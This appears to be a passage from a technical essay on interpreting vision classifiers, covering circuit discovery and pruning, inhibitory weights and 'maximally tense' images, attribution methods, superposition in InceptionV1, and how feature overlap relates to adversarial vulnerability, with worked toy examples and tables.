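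*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) comes closer to testing what a vision model depends on. Zhang found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in the transformer DeiT-III, then removed 70% of the model's weights without retraining, which damaged its predictions. Restoring the missing weights in a class's own circuit undid most of the damage to that class. Restoring the same number in other classes' circuits or in random parts of the model helped far less. Other circuits might still do the same work, but these results show that the ones Zhang found contain weights their classes rely on.

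### Smaller circuits and more stable ones

Keeping the highest-scoring parts doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit. In language models, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that learning which parts to keep produces much smaller circuits than keeping those with the highest gradient scores, at every level of performance tested. The 13 kernels behind conv3:56 may therefore be more than are needed to compute it. But Khakzar and colleagues showed that a search that rewards only small size and matching activations can select neurons that were inactive in the full network.

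"Smallest" can mean several things. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0, and the network outputs the XOR of all six. Equal values cancel in pairs, so the output is x₂.

- The first part alone is the smallest correct circuit.
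- The second and fourth parts together also give x₂. Neither can be removed, so this is another minimal circuit, and it has nothing in common with the first.
- The first three parts are correct too. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ does not.

Cancellation can mislead a search that removes one part at a time. In the last case, each copy of x₁ looks essential because it cancels the other.

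Hadad and colleagues also tested whether circuits in small image classifiers stay accurate when the input changes slightly. One search checked the circuit only on sampled pictures, while the other removed a part only if software could prove that the circuit's logits stayed close to the full network's for every picture in a small neighbourhood of the samples. In the table, parts are neurons for handwritten digits and filters for the other datasets.

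| Pictures | Average parts, sampled search | Share that passed the proof | Average parts, proven search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

Adding a few more parts made every circuit reliable in this sense, but the time per circuit on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.23 seconds to about 50 minutes. Proofs of this kind are not yet practical for the largest models.

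The choice of pictures also affects which parts survive. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) repeat the search many times, each time randomly deleting pictures from the set that defines the circuit, and keep only the parts selected consistently. If each picture has a 90% chance of deletion and a part must appear in more than 95% of the searches, their theorem guarantees, with high confidence, that the part will stay in the circuit after any five additions, deletions or replacements in the original set. For the class "African crocodile", the method kept neurons for teeth and dropped one for birds. On unusual pictures, the stable circuits improved accuracy by up to 56% with up to 41% fewer neurons. But the method can't identify every irrelevant part, and would keep the bird neuron if nearly all the crocodile photographs contained birds.

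Starting from a sparse network may not make circuits simpler either. Hamblin and colleagues used the penalised AlexNet because they expected it to contain sparser circuits. Zhang tested a similar expectation in DeiT-III by pruning its weights and retraining it to recover accuracy. The class circuits then had about three times fewer weights with 70% pruning and nine times fewer with 90%. But they included slightly more units, such as neurons and attention heads. The circuits averaged 15.0% of the model's units before pruning and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more afterwards, so anyone trying to understand a class circuit would still have at least as many units to interpret.

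## Images that excite and inhibit the same feature

A duck's bill is yellow, smooth and slightly curved, like a banana. A network with a banana feature must keep that feature from firing at the bill, even though bills and bananas share some simpler features. Inhibition from corners solves a smaller version of this problem for AlexNet's circle detector. Explanations of a feature usually list only the parts that excite it, such as legs, ears and eyes for a rabbit detector. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, call such explanations "fundamentally incomplete", since about half the weights in a typical deep network are negative.

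### Why excitation alone is not enough

Perhaps a network could reject the duck by adding up positive evidence and setting a high enough threshold. Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, prove that there are simple functions no such network can compute, however many layers it has. Write x ≤ y if no entry in the list x is larger than the matching entry in y. The proof has three steps:

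1. If x ≤ y and the weights W contain no negative numbers, then Wx + b ≤ Wy + b for any biases b, because no entry of W(y − x) can be negative.
2. The proof assumes an activation function that never decreases as its input grows, such as ReLU, sigmoid or tanh. Applying it preserves the order too.
3. Every layer therefore preserves the order, and so does the whole network F. If x ≤ y, then F(x) ≤ F(y).

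XOR breaks this rule because it gives 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1), even though (1, 0) ≤ (1, 1). A network without negative weights must give (1, 1) at least as high an output as (1, 0), so it can't approximate XOR with an error below 0.5 on both inputs. That would require F(1, 0) to be above 0.5 and F(1, 1) to be below it.

A single negative weight is enough to solve the problem:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

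| Input | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The second neuron fires only when both inputs are present, and its weight of −2 then cancels the first neuron's contribution. The second neuron also has a bias of −1, but the proof allows biases of any sign. A negative bias can only set a threshold, while the negative weight lets additional evidence lower the output.

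Wang and colleagues extend the proof to networks with convolution, max pooling and skip connections, and describe three kinds of classification that are impossible without negative weights. With two input features, the boundary between two classes cannot slope upwards, which rules out comparisons such as "more yellow than feathers". The boundary also cannot form a closed shape, so the network can't pick out inputs with moderate amounts of both features. Neither class can consist of two separate regions, as both do in XOR. The first limit is the closest to the duck problem, because computing a banana feature requires comparing evidence for a banana with evidence for a duck.

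The proof does not say where in the network the subtraction has to happen. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, show that it can all wait until the end. They start from the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b,

where a is a neuron's total excitation and b its total inhibition. Instead of subtracting, the rewritten network passes on max(a, b) and b as two separate numbers. In the next layer, a positive weight keeps each number in its own stream, and a negative weight, with its sign removed, sends each number to the other stream. Repeating this turns any ReLU network into two networks with no negative weights, and subtracting the second one's output from the first one's gives the original output.

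The two streams also keep information that the ReLU discards. In the invented dog-head neuron from the start, the picture with ears, fur and whiskers has a = 2.8 and b = 2.9, counting the bias as inhibition, so the streams carry 2.9 and 2.9. For the picture with none of the three features, they carry 0.2 and 0.2. The difference between the streams is zero for both pictures, but only the first picture contains strong evidence both for and against a dog head. However, the numbers grow very quickly with depth because nothing cancels, so Zimmermann and Loho had to keep shifting or scaling them down.

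### Why the most inhibiting pictures mislead

Since dataset examples show what excites a neuron, it seems natural to study inhibition in the same way, by looking at the pictures that push the sum before the ReLU furthest below zero. Some invented numbers for a banana neuron show the problem:

| Picture | Excitation | Inhibition | Sum before ReLU | Activation | Activation without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
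| Banana | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Duck's bill | 3 | −3.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 3 |
| Gravel | 0 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

A search for the most inhibiting picture finds the gravel, but the neuron wouldn't have fired on gravel even without that inhibition. The inhibition from the duck's bill is weaker, but it stops the neuron from firing by mistake. Later layers receive zero in both cases, whether the sum is −6 or −0.2. The gradient through a ReLU is also zero for negative sums, so training puts little pressure on how values far below zero are organised.

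In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha, Konkle and Alvarez tested whether people could see a connection between the images that most excite a feature and those that most inhibit it. They used 15 features from each of three layers. The 48 participants had to match a feature's most exciting images to its most inhibiting ones from nine options, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. People did better than chance for the first layer (p ≈ 0.00001), but not for the later ones.

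The first-layer result makes sense because those filters apply directly to the pixels. If a filter prefers a light stripe on a dark background, a dark stripe on a light background inhibits it most, and people can recognise the resemblance. Deeper features have no such simple opposite. Because people fail to match the most inhibiting pictures with those that excite the same feature, the inhibiting pictures are a poor tool for a human analyst, though the two may still be related in a way that the network uses and people miss.

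The curve detector mixed3b:379 is a partial exception, because the images that inhibit it most contain curves in the wrong orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) reports that the neuron's sum before the ReLU averages about −200 over the dataset, and most inputs leave it well below zero. Even for this neuron, knowing which images inhibit it most does not reveal which ones would have made it fire without inhibition.

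Some neurons in the brain can respond to an image by firing less as well as by firing more. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recorded 453 neurons in area V1 of the macaque visual cortex and 394 in area V4, and trained neural network models to predict their responses. Many neurons fired steadily when the monkey saw a plain grey screen. For these, the least activating pictures were as similar to one another as the most activating ones, and in the recordings, the pictures the models ranked lowest pushed firing below the baseline. Other neurons were nearly silent for all but a few pictures. The models predicted their strongest responses well, but the pictures they ranked lowest could fall almost anywhere when ranked by recorded response. A neuron after a ReLU resembles the second group, because its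 output cannot go below zero.

### Measuring tension

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues propose studying pictures like the duck's bill instead, which excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. They call them maximally tense images. To find them, one needs to measure excitation and inhibition separately. Let f be the target feature's value before the ReLU, or a logit, and let aᵢ be the activations in an earlier layer l. Gradient times activation gives each of them an attribution:

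Aᵢ = aᵢ · ∂f/∂aᵢ.

The positive and negative attributions then go into separate totals:

E⁺ = Σ max(Aᵢ, 0)

E⁻ = Σ min(Aᵢ, 0).

An image is maximally tense when both totals are large in magnitude. In the table above, the duck's bill has totals of 3 and −3.2, while the gravel has 0 and −6. In the XOR network, the output is zero for both (1, 1) and (0, 0), but the totals from the hidden layer are 2 and −2 for (1, 1) and 0 and 0 for (0, 0).

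These totals are useful only if they reflect what the network computes. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues checked this on 20 logits by comparing the totals with the logits' actual values across pictures. The two matched closely for most layers but poorly when the logits were attributed back to the pixels.

The XOR network shows how this can happen. It has no biases between the hidden layer and the output, so the hidden neurons' attributions for (1, 1) add up to 2 − 2 = 0, which is correct. If we attribute the output to x₁ and x₂ instead, the gradient for each input is 1 − 2 = −1, because both hidden neurons are active. Both attributions are negative and add up to −2, so they no longer show the excitation. The missing +2 comes from the second neuron's bias, which the gradient doesn't include. For (0, 0), the bias has no effect because that neuron is inactive. The error therefore varies between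 inputs, and more layers create more chances for such errors.

Batch normalization adds further constants of this kind. Many networks use it between layers to rescale each neuron's values with an average μ and a spread σ from training:

γ(a − μ)/σ + β.

In a trained network, γ, μ, σ and β are fixed. Gradient times activation counts the part that varies, γa/σ, and leaves out the constant β − γμ/σ. If a is 5, μ is 4, γ and σ are 1 and β is 0, the output is 1 but the attribution is 5. If only a weighted sum follows this step, the error is the same for every picture and doesn't affect how well the totals track the target. If later ReLUs let the constant through for some pictures and block it for others, the error varies between pictures.

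A common alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as all zeros, to the actual activations. Its attributions add up to the change in the output between the two ends, but they can still hide cancellation between excitation and inhibition. In the XOR network, the gradient for each input is 1 for the first half of the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and −1 for the second half. It averages to zero, so both attributions are zero, which matches the output. To see the cancellation, the analyst has to choose a layer where the exciting and inhibiting features are separate.

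Summing contributions too early can also hide opposing effects in real networks. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, used integrated gradients to measure how each channel in ResNet-50 affected the highest logit on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. They summed each channel's positive and negative contributions separately over positions. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, so a net figure per channel would hide much of their activity. This correlation weakened steadily with depth. Melander and colleagues suggest that edges and textures at neighbouring positions are strongly correlated and that both signs are needed in early channels to remove the overlap, but they do not test this. They measured effects on class scores, so the pattern could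 be different for a feature halfway through the network.

### Two kinds of tension in a curve detector

The neuron mixed3b:379 shows why even a map of positions may not be enough. In some of its maximally tense images, a curve in the preferred orientation excites the neuron in one part of its window, while a curve in a wrong orientation inhibits it in another. Summing the attributions over channels at each position gives a heat map that shows both effects.

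In other pictures, excitation and inhibition happen at the same position, through different channels. The heat map then fails, as in this invented example with two positions:

| Picture | Attributions on the left | Attributions on the right | Heat map | E⁺ and E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves in different places | +3 | −3 | +3, −3 | 3 and −3 |
| Both influences in one place | +3 and −3 | none | 0, 0 | 3 and −3 |

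The totals are the same for both pictures, but the second heat map is blank, as if the picture contained nothing relevant. To understand that picture, a researcher has to see which channels excite the neuron and which inhibit it.

### Drawing the two sides separately

Many of the pictures that most excite mixed3b:379 show clocks, and the activation alone can't show whether the neuron responds to the clock or to a curve in it. *Curve Detectors* used an early version of a solution to this problem. Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to the neuron, took absolute values, and optimized a new picture to excite the earlier neurons in those proportions. The new picture showed the curves that had affected the neuron, including faint ones that a person had missed when labelling the photographs. But taking absolute values removed the signs, so the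 picture mixed excitation with inhibition.

Attribution inversion keeps them apart. It works on one picture at a time:

1. Run the picture through the network and compute the attribution to the target of every activation in the chosen layer.
2. Put the positive attributions in one list and the negative ones in another, with zeros everywhere else.
3. Drop the minus signs from the second list, since the aim is to draw the features that did the inhibiting.
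4. For each list, optimize a picture so that it activates the layer in the same pattern.

One resulting picture shows what excited the target, and the other shows what inhibited it. This works even when both influences come from the same position, because the lists keep the channels separate. For a duck's bill, the first picture might show a yellow curve, and the second perhaps an eye or feathers.

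Optimization produces these pictures, so the concerns about feature visualization from the curve detectors apply here too. One advantage of attribution inversion is that it starts from a photograph and the activations it caused, so its target is a pattern that occurred on a real input. However, the fourth step can still add details that were not in the photograph, and the attributions are estimates. If the second picture shows an eye, a researcher should cover the eye in the photograph and check whether the banana feature fires.

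A single picture shows only one way to excite or inhibit a feature. The attribution atlas gives an overview of many:

1. Collect the attributions to the target from a large number of pictures.
2. Arrange them on a flat map so that similar patterns of attribution are close together, whether or not the pictures look alike.
3. Divide the map into cells, average the attributions in each cell, and draw the average by attribution inversion.

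Grouping by attribution instead of activation leaves out features that are present in the picture but don't affect the target. Two photographs of ducks could be far apart on the map if the eye inhibited the banana feature in one and the feathers inhibited it in the other. A cell's average may combine patterns that never occurred together in any picture, and flattening many channels into two dimensions distorts some distances. The atlas is therefore best for choosing which photographs to examine one by one.

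A tense image also doesn't prove that the network has learned to tell two similar things apart, because inhibition that only removes interference between overlapping features produces the same pattern of attributions.

### What inhibition does in trained networks

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez propose that many features have an "inhibitory feature surround", which allows the network to build diverse features that still respond selectively. The name recalls cells in the eye that fire more when light hits the centre of their receptive field and less when it hits the surrounding area. A banana feature's surround would include whatever distinguishes bananas from things with the same colour and shape. The researchers tested the theory by disabling inhibitory connections, which they call "virtual lesions", and report that the results support it. Their conference abstract doesn't give effect sizes,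 so it is hard to judge how much selectivity the features lost.

In *Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models*, Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce also removed inputs by sign and used feature visualization to see what changed. Removing the positive inputs made the visualizations lose the broad structure of the object, while removing the negative inputs mainly changed the background textures. This difference was larger in networks that resist adversarial attacks (small changes to a picture designed to fool a classifier), and it disappeared when activations could go below zero. In intermediate layers, the channels with the most consistently positive outgoing weights responded to compact, object-like features, and those with the most consistently negative outgoing weights responded to features spread over the background.

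On this evidence, inhibition mostly carries context. Context could still help tell a duck's bill from a banana, since a bill usually comes with a head, feathers and perhaps water. But feature visualization probably understates what inhibition does, because it looks for the picture that most excites the neuron and so avoids anything that inhibits it. Negative weights therefore contribute little to the picture, and removing them is bound to have a small effect on the object. Maximally tense images would be a harder test. If the negative inputs matter for telling similar objects apart, removing them should make the banana feature fire at duck bills while its response to bananas barely changes.

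Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce found a related effect in monkeys. When they cleared the background around the feature that a neuron in the visual cortex preferred, the neuron responded more strongly. They think the background had probably been inhibiting the neuron, although they did not record the inhibition directly.

Keeping inhibition may also help when researchers prune a network. Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, pruned AlexNet's positive and negative connections separately, so that neither kind crowded out the other. Their circuits for the 1,000 ImageNet classes needed 6% of the network and were 2% more accurate than the full network. The researchers also changed how they spread the pruning across layers, so balancing excitation and inhibition may explain only part of the improvement.

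## A car feature stored in dog neurons

InceptionV1 has a neuron in mixed4c that detects cars. Window features excite it from the upper part of its receptive field, and wheel features excite it from the lower part. Olah and colleagues found that in the next module, mixed4d, the network spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, instead of passing it to a dedicated car neuron.

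Those dog neurons are polysemantic because they also respond to cars. Another polysemantic neuron, mixed4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization for that neuron produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle shared property. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the connection between them represents 25 possible connections between meanings, which an analyst can't consider separately.

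The network separates out cars in mixed4c before mixing them with dogs. This is evidence against the idea that it has to mix them because the computations that detect them are entangled. Olah and colleagues therefore call polysemantic neurons "in some sense, deliberate". They propose that the network saves neurons through superposition, storing more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions.

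Their essay doesn't report how many dog neurons carry the car feature, how strongly cars excite them, or how later layers recover the feature. Shared neurons also don't prove that a layer holds more features than neurons. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues list other causes of sharing in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025). For example, a network's features may not line up with its neurons, or noise during training may favour storing a feature in several places. Bozoukov's sparse autoencoders covered both layers of the car circuit. The account would be much stronger if such an autoencoder found a car feature in mixed4d whose direction included the dog neurons, and if subtracting that feature lowered the logits for cars.

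### Three features in two neurons

A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Suppose each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 and an activation aᵢ, and the layer's activations h are the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. Reading feature j along its own direction gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all the other features i.

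The first term is the feature itself. The rest is interference, which depends on how active the other features are and how much their directions overlap with vⱼ.

In an invented example, two neurons, A and B, store three features: terrier (1, 0), poodle (0, 1) and car (0.6, 0.8). The two dog directions are at right angles, but the car direction overlaps with them by 0.6 and 0.8. The next layer recovers the features like this:

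- Terrier = ReLU(A − 0.75B)
- Poodle = ReLU(B − 4A/3)
- Car = 5 × ReLU(0.6A + 0.8B − 0.8)

| Picture | A | B | Terrier | Poodle | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Poodle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Terrier and car | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Terrier and poodle | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |

A negative weight keeps the terrier neuron from responding to cars, because a car adds 0.6 to the neuron's sum through A and subtracts 0.6 through B. This doesn't work for the car neuron. The car direction is a mixture of the two dog directions, so any weights that give zero for both dogs also give zero for a car. The car neuron needs a negative bias instead. Its bias of −0.8 is just large enough to cancel the interference from a poodle, and the factor of 5 restores the scale. Unlike the effect of a negative weight, a bias doesn't grow with the interference,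 so a terrier feature with an activation of 2 would produce a false car signal of 5 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 2.

The first three rows are correct, so two neurons are enough as long as only one feature is present. The last two rows are wrong. A terrier and a poodle together look like a strong car, a weak terrier and no poodle. This is why Olah and colleagues stress that sharing works if cars and dogs don't occur together. If the combinations in the last two rows are rare in training, getting them wrong adds little error, and the network saves a neuron.

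### Cancellation between unrelated features

A picture of a car excites and inhibits the hypothetical terrier neuron by amounts that cancel, so the picture counts as "tense", just like a duck's bill that both excites and inhibits a banana feature. The car and terrier features only share neurons, but an analyst might wrongly conclude that the network has learned what distinguishes terriers from cars.

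Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, checked whether trained networks show this pattern. Their first networks computed the absolute values of six inputs. The absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so an exact solution needs two hidden neurons per input, or 12 for all six. They trained networks with 12, 10, 8 and 6 hidden neurons on data in which each input was zero 99% of the time. For each size, they tried 1,000 random starting points and kept the best network. They then switched on one input at a time and added up the positive and negative attributions from the hidden layer to each output.

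With 12 hidden neurons, each input excited its own output and had no effect on the other five. With fewer neurons, each input also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and these effects grew as the number of neurons fell. The networks still gave good answers because excitation exceeded inhibition only at the correct output.

In a second experiment, the networks computed XOR for six separate pairs of inputs. When both inputs in a pair were on, even networks with enough neurons showed cancellation, because that is how they produced the correct output of zero. Networks with too few neurons showed this useful cancellation too, but they also had large excitation and inhibition that cancelled at the outputs for unrelated pairs. Attribution totals alone are not enough to tell useful cancellation from cancellation between unrelated pairs, so observing cancellation does not prove that two features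 are related.

The smaller networks also made larger errors when more features were active at once, as expected from the invented example. The networks with 12 hidden neurons made no errors on any combination of inputs.

### Photographs that affect almost every neuron

Researchers know which outputs an input should affect in a toy network but not in InceptionV1, so Hamblin, Saha and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of superposition. A feature that overlaps with many others should excite and inhibit many neurons in the next layer, whatever those neurons detect. A photograph containing that feature would then have large attributions to all of those neurons. They expected to find this mainly in deeper layers, because superposition works best for features that are usually absent, and early layers detect edges, which appear in almost every photograph.

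They picked 20 random neurons in each layer and found the photographs with the largest attributions to each neuron, counting excitation and inhibition alike. With 100 photographs per neuron, the share of unique images is

U = number of different photographs / (20 × 100).

U is 1 if no photograph appears twice, and 0.05 if all 20 neurons have the same 100 photographs. When the researchers chose photographs by activation, U stayed close to 1 in every layer, so the neurons responded most strongly to different photographs. U fell substantially in the deeper layers when they chose by attribution. Some photographs were in the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 neurons. These photographs tended to show one obvious thing, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle, so it is less likely that they affected so many neurons because they contained many different objects.

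This matches the prediction, but at least two other explanations are possible. Attributions scale with activations, so a photograph that strongly activates a whole layer will tend to have large attributions to most neurons in the next layer, with or without superposition. A dog's face may also be relevant to many deep neurons, since evidence for and against other breeds is useful for detecting any one breed.

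The first explanation would be fairly easy to test by comparing only photographs with similar total activation. A stronger test would be to train versions of the network with wider layers. If superposition causes the fall in U, the extra neurons should make the fall smaller.

### Circuits that use every neuron

In the invented example, each recovered feature has a short formula. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) found that training can produce a much less tidy solution. The task was to compute AND for all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, with exactly three inputs on at a time. The standard network had 1,000 hidden neurons. Nearly all of a neuron's incoming weights took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no discernible pattern. Every hidden neuron contributed to every output.

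For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to which of the two weights each input has. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on, their activations are:

| Inputs | Both weights positive (P) | Only first positive (Q) | Only second positive (R) | Both negative (N) | 4(P + N − Q − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
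| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column, AND, depends on cancellation in every row except the last. The third active input adds noise to each neuron, but the output averages over many neurons in each group, which removes most of it. By Newgas's approximate calculation, the variance of the error from each input grows like s²/d, where s is the number of active inputs and d the number of hidden neurons. With few active inputs, this is better than a known design in which each neuron reads only a few inputs.

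The network used this dense solution even when it had 4,950 hidden neurons, enough to give each AND its own neuron. A search for a small set of connections that computes one AND would therefore fail. Real classifiers may spread their computations out less. Newgas used independent inputs and a penalty on large weights, which favors spreading a computation out, and the solution broke down when too many inputs were on at once. In AlexNet, a handful of kernels was enough to track one filter's activations.

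*Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) appears to show useful features interfering with each other in a larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which is not a classifier but writes answers to questions about pictures. Zhou used a sparse autoencoder to change two sets of features. One set was selective for completing visual patterns, and the other distinguished complex reasoning from plain description. Changing the first set raised accuracy on the test questions by 0.37 percentage points, while changing both lowered it by 1.71 points. Zhou concludes that features which help separately can hurt in combination.

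The experiment doesn't establish this. Zhou doesn't report the effect of the second set alone, so it may never have been helpful. Zhou also doubled the first set's activations but halved the combined set's, to make the total change about equally large. Halving the activations of useful features should lower accuracy even if the features don't interfere at all. In a control, shuffling which features belonged to each set also lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points. The average contributions of the two sets had a cosine similarity of −0.33, so they partly cancel, which is better evidence for overlap.

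### Attacks that add up small overlaps

Interference does little harm if it stays below the threshold set by a neuron's bias, but an attacker can look for pictures in which it exceeds that threshold. Suppose a car feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 other features, and the neuron that reads it has a bias of −0.2. One of those 50 features at full strength adds 0.1, which is too little to overcome the bias. If an attacker raises all 50 by just 0.08, they add 50 × 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.4, and the neuron fires even though no single feature has changed much.

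*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks became more vulnerable to such attacks as they stored more features per dimension, but left open whether this holds in practical networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was present. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training on attacked inputs reduced both vulnerability and superposition.

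Gorton and Lewis then compared an ordinary ResNet18 with versions trained to resist attacks. With the same number of active features, sparse autoencoders rebuilt the robust networks' activations more accurately. This suggests less superposition, but activations that vary mainly along a few directions would also be easier to rebuild, whether or not features overlap. A strong attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351. This is consistent with the attack working through many small overlaps, although an autoencoder may also need more features for any unusual input. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not measure how much of the network's vulnerability it causes.

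In the final layer of a classifier, the overlap is easier to measure because each class has a known direction, the list of weights w that produces its logit. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained vision transformers on ten classes of small photographs, with a bottleneck of 2 to 10 dimensions before the logits. For an attack that turns class s into class t, they predicted the side effect on every other class c from the weights alone:

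w_c · (w_t − w_s).

When an attack made the network mistake a truck for a car, for example, it also suppressed "horse" and boosted "ship". The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the network had two dimensions for the ten classes, but 0.16 when it had ten. The tightest bottleneck also cut ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%, so those networks are far from typical. But Stevinson and colleagues saw a similar trend without a bottleneck when they penalised large weights more heavily, which made the network use fewer dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary.

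If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should always reduce it. Bereska and colleagues found that it doesn't. They estimated the number of features in a layer from how evenly activity is spread over the features of a sparse autoencoder. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

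Four equally active features give F = 4, and one dominant feature gives a value near 1. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In networks with plenty of capacity for a simple task, training against attacks could increase this measure while making the network more robust. The measure decreased when the task was hard or the network was small. This could explain the ResNet18 result, since ImageNet is a hard task for a network of that size. Interference is therefore a plausible cause of some adversarial examples, but the amount of superposition alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a network is.

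### How much sparse autoencoders can separate

Sparse autoencoders can separate the features in some polysemantic neurons. Earlier attempts to classify conv2d1:44, a neuron in the second convolutional layer of InceptionV1, had failed, but Gorton found that it contributes to several clearer features, including brightness gradients at different angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabor filters. The separation is often incomplete, as the leftover double feature from the double curve detector shows. An attempt to extract the car feature from mixed4d would face the same uncertainty. If a learned feature still responded to both cars and dogs, this could reflect either the network or a failure of the autoencoder.

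Even perfect features would not solve the whole problem, because the connections between them still pass through shared neurons. In the invented example, suppose an autoencoder recovers terrier, poodle and car exactly. The next layer's car neuron takes in 0.6A + 0.8B, so its weights before multiplying by 5 are 0.6 from the terrier feature, 0.8 from poodle and 1 from car. The terrier and poodle weights are side effects of the overlap, and the bias normally hides them. Someone reading the weights would therefore think that poodles are good evidence for cars.

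Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study such connections in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note that they ask readers to treat as preliminary. They trained two toy networks on the same task from different random starting points. The useful weights were positive in both networks, but the interference weights differed between them. In a more complex toy model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so an analyst can't ignore the small ones. Removing each weight and measuring the damage would identify the useful ones, but this is impractical for large models because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features.

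One of their experiments closely resembles the case of cars and dogs. A network stored two groups of 100 features, and features from different groups were never active together. Some of the weights between the groups were very large and negative. The network only had to reproduce its inputs, which didn't require telling the groups apart. Inhibition between features that never occur together can leave a network's error unchanged, because the ReLU turns the negative result into zero. A strong negative connection from a car feature to a dog feature is therefore weak evidence that the network uses cars as evidence against dogs.

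Attribution on a single photograph avoids much of this problem because an absent feature contributes nothing, whatever its weights. On a picture of a car, the terrier and poodle features are zero, so the misleading weights of 0.6 and 0.8 have no effect. But the explanation applies only to that picture, and it still includes interference from the features that are present.

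## When features support rival classes

A feature can change a classifier's answer just by raising a rival class's logit, as in the invented example of the beagle and the tabby cat.

### What decides between two classes

If aᵢ is the activation of feature i in the last layer, w(c, i) its weight to class c, and b(c) the bias of that class, then the logit of c in InceptionV1 and most other classifiers is

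z(c) = Σᵢ w(c, i) · aᵢ + b(c).

Subtracting the same expression for a rival class d gives

z(c) − z(d) = Σᵢ [w(c, i) − w(d, i)] · aᵢ + b(c) − b(d).

The network ranks c above d when z(c) − z(d) is positive, and after softmax, c is e^(z(c) − z(d)) times as probable as d. A feature's effect on this comparison depends on the difference between its weights for c and d. If the weights are equal, the feature has no effect, however active it is.

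In this invented example, the picture shows a grey whale and both biases are zero:

| Feature | Activation | Weight to "grey whale" | Weight to "great white shark" | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Mottled grey skin | 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | +1.4 |
| Dark triangle above the water | 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | −1.8 |

The logits are 6.4 for the whale and 6.8 for the shark, so the network wrongly answers shark. The dark triangle feature causes this error, even though its weight to "grey whale" is positive. Removing it lowers the whale's logit to 5.4 and the shark's to 4.0, which corrects the answer. The open water feature has no effect on this choice, though it would matter a great deal if the rival were "minivan".

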